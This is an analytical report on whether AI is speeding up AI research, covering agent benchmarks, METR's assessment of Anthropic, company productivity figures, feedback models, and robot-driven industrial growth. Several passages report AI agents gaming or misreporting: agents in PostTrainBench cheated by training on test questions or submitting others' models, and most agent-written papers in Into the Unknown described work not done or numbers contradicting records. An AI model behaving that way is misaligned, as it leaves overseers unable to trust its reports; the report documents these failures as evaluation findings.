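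The pilot measures how much more one model helps than an earlier one. It does not measure AI's total benefit, because everyone in it worked with AI, but the comparison between models is more relevant to whether AI-driven improvement compounds. Repeating the pilot with each new model would show whether the gains from one model to the next are getting larger.

### Agents that train models

In other tests, an agent does the work alone. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one H100 to improve a small language model that had only been pretrained. The agent had to find data and write the training code to raise the model's score on one test, such as competition mathematics or coding. The table gives weighted averages over four small models and seven tests.

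| Who prepared the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Nobody, but the prompt included worked examples | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The companies that made the models | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6 tripled the original score, but much of that gain was easy because the untrained models often failed to follow the required answer format. A few worked examples in the prompt were enough to raise their score to 18.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent.

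The companies' score is a demanding baseline because their training takes thousands of GPU-hours. But the companies want a model that is good at many things, whereas an agent could concentrate on one test. This helped one agent train Google's Gemma model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that somebody else had trained. When Rank and colleagues caught a run cheating, they gave it the untrained model's score.

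A harder test is to improve something that people have already spent years improving. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. They cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews and an AI review of the code that each further 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

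METR then let six models try to beat a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models found no improvements that held up on retesting. METR calculated that Opus 4.8 and people would make equal progress with a budget of $3,300 each, and that the agent would make more progress than people only on smaller budgets.

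The $3,300 figure depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. It would be $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if the same gain cost them $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, and called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs".

In the human record, the cost of each 1% improvement barely changed while training time halved from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β near zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

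### The apple-picking model

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why agents might beat people on a small budget and lose on a large one. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of the apples, while agents can reach only the low ones but use less of the budget to pick each one.

Let q be the share of apples within the agents' reach. Let x_H and x_A be the money spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which that money finds apples. The share of apples left is:

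q × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−q) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term counts the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick. In the table, agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. People pick about 10% of all the apples with their first $100,000.

| Budget | People only | Agents only | Agents first, then people |
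|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| $500,000 | 39% | 37% | 45% |
| $1 million | 63% | 40% | 66% |
| $2 million | 86% | 40% | 88% |

In the last column, the company switches to people after spending about $200,000 on agents. The agents save it about $90,000 compared with using people alone, no matter how much it spends afterward. Running the same agents again yields almost no further improvement because they have already found the easy gains. The standard growth models instead treat AI as extra researchers, who would raise the rate of progress for as long as they worked.

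Each new model can find improvements that earlier models could not, so progress would come in jumps. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like steady growth. Improvement would sustain itself if the gains one generation of agents found increased the next generation's ability to find more by a larger amount than the previous increase. This depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond the current agents' ability, which nobody knows.

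The NanoGPT results fit the model well, since the agents found a few easy gains and then slowed down. In a similar experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they shortened training by about 11%. But the model leaves out the possibility that a human discovery creates new easy gains for agents, which would make their contribution last longer.

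### TasteVal

Finding the harder improvements takes research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from their programming skill. The AI model or human expert under test described each experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the results.

The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them. In a similar task that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote but did not use, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of five billion in nine languages, and scores well if a small model trained on that text predicts new text accurately. Every attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

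Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A model that needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 would count as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

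Among leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Final scores, measured against the experts' results, have doubled about every 15 months throughout.

The two trends are compatible because extra compute raises a score only a little late in an attempt. If each doubling of compute raises the expert's score by 5%, a model that finishes only 5% ahead needs about half the compute to match the expert. The three-month doubling is therefore good evidence that AI is learning to save compute, but much weaker evidence that its discoveries are improving at the same pace.

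Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to judge how original 540 of the models' solutions were. It found none with a truly new component, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts invented nothing new either, and 72% of their solutions also combined known methods. The tasks therefore show only that skilled use of existing ideas scores well with 40 hours of computing, not that people are more original than AI. Solutions that changed a known method were very rare before GPT-5.6 Sol and have since become more common, which suggests that the agents are becoming more original.

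People still did some things better. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

### Better experiments and the compute bottleneck

Choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers who learn 2.3 times as much from each hour of computing would raise the ceiling that fixed compute puts on research output from 2 to 4.6. If their efficiency kept doubling every three months, the ceiling would rise 16-fold a year, much faster than chip sales are growing.

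TasteVal also directly tests whether more reasoning can substitute for compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 reason for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost by 53%. The model then used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, though the 95% range of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. In these attempts, it often predicted a result and listed the conditions for stopping an experiment early.

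Cunningham and colleagues put the software loop at about 9% per ECI point, below the 15% it would need to sustain itself, but their estimate left out taste. On TasteVal, efficiency with compute has recently risen by about 15% per ECI point. Jaffe and Sherburn find that adding this gain would make the loop self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham's group considers plausible.

The calculation assumes that AI directs all the research and that the trend holds at the scale of leading models. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only for the more favourable values, and it would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. TasteVal therefore strengthens the case for acceleration after full automation much more than the case for acceleration before it.

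### Research without a score

In TasteVal, an agent can measure its progress after every experiment, which researchers often cannot do. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the model because the experts had seen their scores.

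In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did not use a score. They gave the research questions from two unpublished AI papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with one agent for each paper. Each agent had six days and $3,000 in model credits to write its own paper, which the original authors then reviewed.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of fixing it. Both finished with more than half their credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

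Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but a larger test outside AI research had similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at American national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

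The ability to choose what to study is even harder to test, because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model must pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences only 77% of the time. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the chosen project would have succeeded.

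### Long projects, large runs and hardware

The longest of these tests gave agents six days, while some AI research takes years. The agents' experiments also used very little computation. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do the computation for a 40-hour TasteVal attempt in less than a tenth of a second. An agent that learns from such small experiments could miss algorithms that help most at larger scale, like the transformer, or choose methods that stop working at that scale. TasteVal also allows only one experiment at a time, while large companies run many at once.

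None of the tests involved designing a chip or running a factory, so they provide evidence about the software loop but very little about the other two. Researchers could test agents on circuit layout in a similar way, but testing them on developing a new manufacturing process would be much harder because each trial takes so long.

AI companies can observe longer projects and larger runs, but outsiders see little of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

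## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

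Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### The benchmark estimate

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

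| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3–3 |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | – |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% confidence interval, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed widens the range to 1.1 to 2.9. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than assumed in the index, the newest models have gained more than their scores suggest. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't show whether the pace of progress rose slightly or nearly tripled.

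METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

It also matters whether Anthropic made one large jump or began to progress faster. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, and the same rate of progress before and after it, could explain the released models alone. Including unreleased models makes a single jump much less plausible and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

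The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to allow for both a jump and a faster rate afterwards. In this version, the later rate was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if researchers needed ten weeks to start benefiting from the new model. dprkay suspects the speedup was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently. This is possible, but the individual scores are too uncertain to confirm it.

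### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would still be about 1.2 times the earlier pace. With the same 80% share, AI adds about a quarter of the earlier pace if the pace has risen 1.3-fold, and 1.6 times the earlier pace if it has tripled.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because it reviewed Anthropic's internal compute data and because the change would have had to be enormous. The recent industry trend of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to about 8.6-fold annual growth in effective compute. A company whose training compute normally grew fivefold a year would have to increase it about 43-fold in a year to gain ECI points twice as fast through training compute alone.

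Other explanations remain. A company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total compute growing any faster. It can also hire more researchers or improve its training data. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

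METR thinks such factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much of the speedup came from AI. The 80% figure is therefore a judgement by people who saw more evidence than the public, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

Brinsa reports that one researcher said in an interview that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because coding each one could take up to two days. With AI's help, they now test far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described early "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

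### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying these could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

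Without this material, readers cannot tell why METR attributed most of the gain to AI. They also cannot check another finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for compounding than the size of the speedup, because it concerns whether the acceleration can continue.

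METR disclosed two other limitations. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between safety work and improving capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic had reasons to want both a high and a low figure. As Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress. But its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

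METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

### Reinforcement learning as the rival explanation

The blogger nostalgebraist attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025 to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so after its rate of improvement also doubled, it caught up and took the lead.

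If AI agents had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning, the best models in the industry would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist sees no sign of this. The public ECI data show no sign of it either, since the record for reasoning models was still following a straight line in August 2026. The theory could also explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies, whose progress had sped up earlier.

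In a related comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst argues that capabilities began to accelerate at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers, and that companies may be expanding expensive methods from a very low starting point. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can easily increase that amount tenfold. Once the share reaches half, the amount can at most double before it can grow only as fast as total compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicts for similar reasons that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

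METR's finding on training compute doesn't refute this explanation, because reinforcement learning can take a larger share of training compute even if the total grows no faster than before. The timing is less convincing, because Anthropic had already released a model trained to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The explanation therefore works only if the method reached sufficient scale several months later. It also explains the start of the acceleration better than its continuation through October 2026, which METR thinks was mainly due to AI.

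OpenAI offers a better test than Anthropic of whether AI assistance is speeding up progress. OpenAI had already gained from reinforcement learning, so a second lasting acceleration there would be harder to explain without AI assistance. Its pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, but the company may have been catching up after a slow period. The public evidence therefore fits a combination of both explanations, with reinforcement learning more important in 2025 and AI assistance increasingly important in 2026.

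### Anthropic's figures on code and research

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code in the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

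METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies a large gain. Assuming that each line is as useful as before, he concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. For example, suppose coding is a third of the input to research and its elasticity of substitution with the other work is 1. Eight times as much code then doubles research output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. But if the additional lines are worth only half as much, the gain falls to about 1.6-fold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

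In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff in October, the average answer was about 12 times with the best internal model. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to explain what the March survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR had found similar problems, including the sample size and wording, in an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

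Several of its other measurements concern work that Claude directed:

- On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.
- Given code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025. Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.
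- In a safety research project, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and training on correct answers, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent about a week on it.

The third result is the closest to independent research because the agents designed every experiment. But people still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute.

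Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement by finding 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, then asking the models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% therefore shows that the models improved, but not that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

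Faster coding has already created a new bottleneck because people can't review all the code Claude writes. Anthropic relates this to Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace.

### OpenAI's figures on tasks and spending

OpenAI also counts the work that researchers hand to agents. In September 2026 it announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's estimate that agents did three days' work for each day a human researcher worked.

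OpenAI published success rates in November. Working without help, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports the 46% figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

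Doubling an AI agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves, because somebody has to check every attempt. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task if the agent fails. Using the agent saves an average of 11 minutes at a 23% success rate and 53 minutes at 46%, almost five times as much. Even at the higher rate, researchers finish such tasks only about 1.4 times as fast, and the overall speedup is smaller if they keep the most important work for themselves.

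Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They may learn to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would raise the success rate, or they may trust the agents with harder work, which would lower it. The doubling since March is good evidence that agents have become more useful, but it does not measure how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI graph that daily use at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. OpenAI's actual costs may be far below list prices, but spending cannot keep doubling every five weeks for long. Some of the gain in research therefore comes from buying more AI labour as well as from better AI.

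### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

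Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different account a month later. In an interview covered by The News International (November 2026), he said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. As research gets harder, a company may need increasingly good AI just to maintain its pace. AI would then account for much of each year's progress without speeding it up. Google's situation may also have changed between October and late November. The October statement is stronger evidence about speed, because it reports a measured trend, while the interview gives one executive's view of the causes.

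### Do the companies measure the same thing?

Some published figures measure how much staff use AI, others count code or finished tasks, and a few measure how quickly the resulting models improve.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own speed with AI, October 2026 | 12 times |
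| Anthropic | Growth in AECI since October 2025 compared with before | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI | Success on tasks of two to four hours, October compared with March 2026 | 46%, up from 23% |
| Google DeepMind | Growth in its capability index, reported in October 2026 | No significant speedup |

Only the third and fifth rows measure the speed of progress in AI capability. They differ in their tests and possibly in their baseline periods. A company that had already sped up in 2024, for example, could report steady progress in 2026 while improving as fast as Anthropic. OpenAI has its own version of the ECI, so the three companies could make a fairer comparison if they used the same tests and dates.

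The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to research speed. AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google, but only Anthropic appears to have sped up. Google's researchers may delegate less of the important work to AI, or other bottlenecks may limit their research more.

### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This would correspond to a recursive reproduction number of 0.1 to 0.2, where the threshold is 1. An initial 1% gain would lead to a total gain of between 1.11% and 1.25% before the effect died out.

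Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that AI's impressive results on narrow tasks bring sharply diminishing returns. Companies already need exponentially more resources to keep progressing at the same pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He saw no signs of runaway acceleration in the available data. He still expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of other technologies, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

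The best reply to Naam, though an indirect one, is Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic assessment, explains why a twofold speedup implies much stronger feedback than it appears to.

Progress depends on both training compute and software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Cotra puts the required software speedup at roughly two- to threefold, allowing for uncertainty about how much of it comes from AI. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the labour speedup must be the square of the software speedup, or four- to ninefold.

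Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more help to maintain it. Cotra concludes that AI may now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, close to their own estimate of twelvefold. She warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

METR's finding weakens Naam's claim that there is no acceleration, which he made five weeks before METR published. But Cotra's calculation supports part of his case, because returns are clearly diminishing if making researchers ten times faster only doubles progress.

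The staff polls allow a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is. Between March and October 2026, the reported speedup rose from 4 to 12 times. dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year, so Anthropic's models would have gained about 17 points in those seven months. This implies that researchers' speed increased by about 7% per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the software loop needs 15% per point to sustain itself if software efficiency is rising threefold a year, or about 7% if it is rising tenfold.

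By the higher threshold, the feedback is a little under half as strong as it needs to be to sustain the loop, and by the lower one it is about strong enough. Both results suggest a stronger loop than Naam estimated. Neither is reliable, because the polls asked different groups for subjective estimates, and a researcher who works faster still has to wait for compute. Naam's conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself remains plausible, but if METR is right, he seems to have overestimated the shortfall.

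### Why a doubled pace is not yet compounding

A doubling in the rate of progress would be a major change even if the rate never rose again. Showing that improvements compound would require evidence that AI's earlier contributions keep raising the rate. The table gives three simplified possibilities, in index points gained in each year ending in October. The figures for the first two years are close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the rest are invented.

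| Effect of AI | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup fades | 15 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Speedup lasts but does not grow | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Speedup compounds | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

The three rows are identical until October 2026, so one measured doubling is not enough to tell them apart. In the growth models, the middle row is possible even when AI does all the research, if diminishing returns outweigh the feedback (λ below β).

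Cotra's argument makes a lasting speedup more informative than a brief one. Because research keeps getting harder, Anthropic could maintain a doubled pace only if its research effort kept growing. If better AI produced that growth without more chips or money, that would be direct evidence of strong feedback. But companies are also buying more AI labour, and OpenAI's heaviest users show how quickly that spending can grow. A growth rate that depends on that spending would fall once the companies ran short of money or chips.

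A better test would compare successive AI models while holding spending on inference and experiments fixed, then check whether each improvement in AI produced a larger gain in research speed than the last. Capability scores alone may become less useful here because Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum on many of the company's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

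## Robots, factories and the replacement of industrial labour

AI companies can speed up their research without changing how fast anyone builds a chip factory. The chip production loop still needs miners, construction crews, electricians and technicians, however good the plans are.

Suppose physical work makes up 70% of the labour needed to build and run a chip factory. If AI did all the thinking instantly and at no cost, and the people who had done that work retrained for physical jobs, the same workforce could build about 1.4 times as many factories (1/0.7). Better plans and machines could raise that figure by making workers more productive. Only robots could stop the number of workers from limiting growth, by raising f_Y, the share of production tasks that AI does.

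### From AI managers to robot factories

The idea that AI could remove this limit is known as the industrial explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that faster research would lead to it. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Once AI and human cognitive labour are similar in total, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth. They expect slower progress in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, which probably include much of mining and manufacturing.

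*The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a first stage of industrial growth in which AI directs human workers. It might guide an inexperienced technician through a repair or schedule deliveries so that crews never have to wait. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That seems optimistic, because better instructions alone would not make a bricklayer ten times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from new machines, which people would first have to build.

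In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and robot-run factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such a system could copy itself about once a year using existing physical technology. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call these systems "autonomous replicators". Their final stage is atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects from individual atoms or molecules, and they discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

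The final stage is the most speculative. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, but they live on ready-made nutrients, and nobody knows how to produce chips or power stations in a similar way. The second stage does not require that ability, so the argument depends mainly on whether robots can take over industrial labour and how quickly their numbers could then grow.

### How reproduction time sets the growth rate

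Suppose a robot works 8,000 hours a year. To keep production growing, each new robot needs its share of the mines, power stations, machine tools and buildings used to make more robots. If building a robot and its share of these takes 8,000 hours of robot work, each robot can add one more every year. One million robots then become two million after a year and about a billion after ten.

| Time to reproduce | Growth per year | Time from 1 million robots to 1 billion |
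|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 50 years |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 20 years |
| 1 year | 2 times | 10 years |
| 3 months | 16 times | 2.5 years |
| 1 week | 4.5 quadrillion times | 10 weeks |

Weekly doubling could not last long. After a year, robots weighing 50 kilograms each would have about three times the mass of the moon.

If the robots in the third row spent half their time making goods for people, each would add only half a robot a year, so their number would grow by 50% a year and double about every 20 months.

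Growth is exponential in every row, so a robot economy could grow extremely fast by making more of the same machines, even if improvements don't compound. Growth becomes super-exponential only if the reproduction time keeps falling. If that time starts at one year and better designs cut it by 10% with each doubling, the first ten doublings take 6.5 years instead of ten, and infinitely many would take ten years in total.

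### An estimate from American industry

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how long a fully automated American economy would take to reproduce itself. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for instance, might list the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

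Binder assumes that robots and chips replace all workers. He then applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the maximum growth rate of an economy that makes everything it needs. He calculates that physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

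The estimate assumes no new technology, so it doesn't depend on how fast research gets harder. It also barely changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they make up a small part of total output. Slow robots would therefore not prevent rapid growth, since the economy could use several in place of each worker, though robots that could not do some essential job at all would be a much bigger problem.

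Chip production may also take longer to double than the economy as a whole. A country could double its output of steel and concrete every year while its production of advanced AI chips grew more slowly, because the machines that print circuits are much harder to make. The chip production loop would then grow at the slower rate.

The economist Robin Hanson points out that growth has sped up dramatically before, though a doubling time of one year would be unprecedented. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he estimates that doubling took a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and 15 years for industrial societies. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 67 times faster with industry, and moving to yearly doubling would make it 15 times faster again. Two earlier transitions are too few to predict a third, but they weaken the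 objection that growth could never change so much.

### Robots in factories today

The actual number of industrial robots is growing much more slowly. Factories had 5 million robots in operation at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 11% more than in 2024. Since the total rose by about 410,000, roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

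Neither past growth in the number of industrial robots nor the forecast for new installations resembles an industrial explosion. At 9% a year, the total would double every eight years and take more than 60 years to reach a billion. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which would be slower growth than in 2025.

China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, and the United States about 38,500, or 6%. The United States, however, receives most of the AI compute. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a country could lose the race to build human-level AI and still achieve industrial dominance. China's lead in robots makes that easier to imagine, although most of today's robots could not run a factory without people.

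Most industrial robots follow a fixed script or a human operator. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible, but companies make far fewer of them. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, roughly 2% of the number of industrial robots installed that year. Humanoids are often the wrong shape for a job, so their sales are an incomplete measure of progress in flexible automation.

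### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 had worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the whole job, while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced the second model as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

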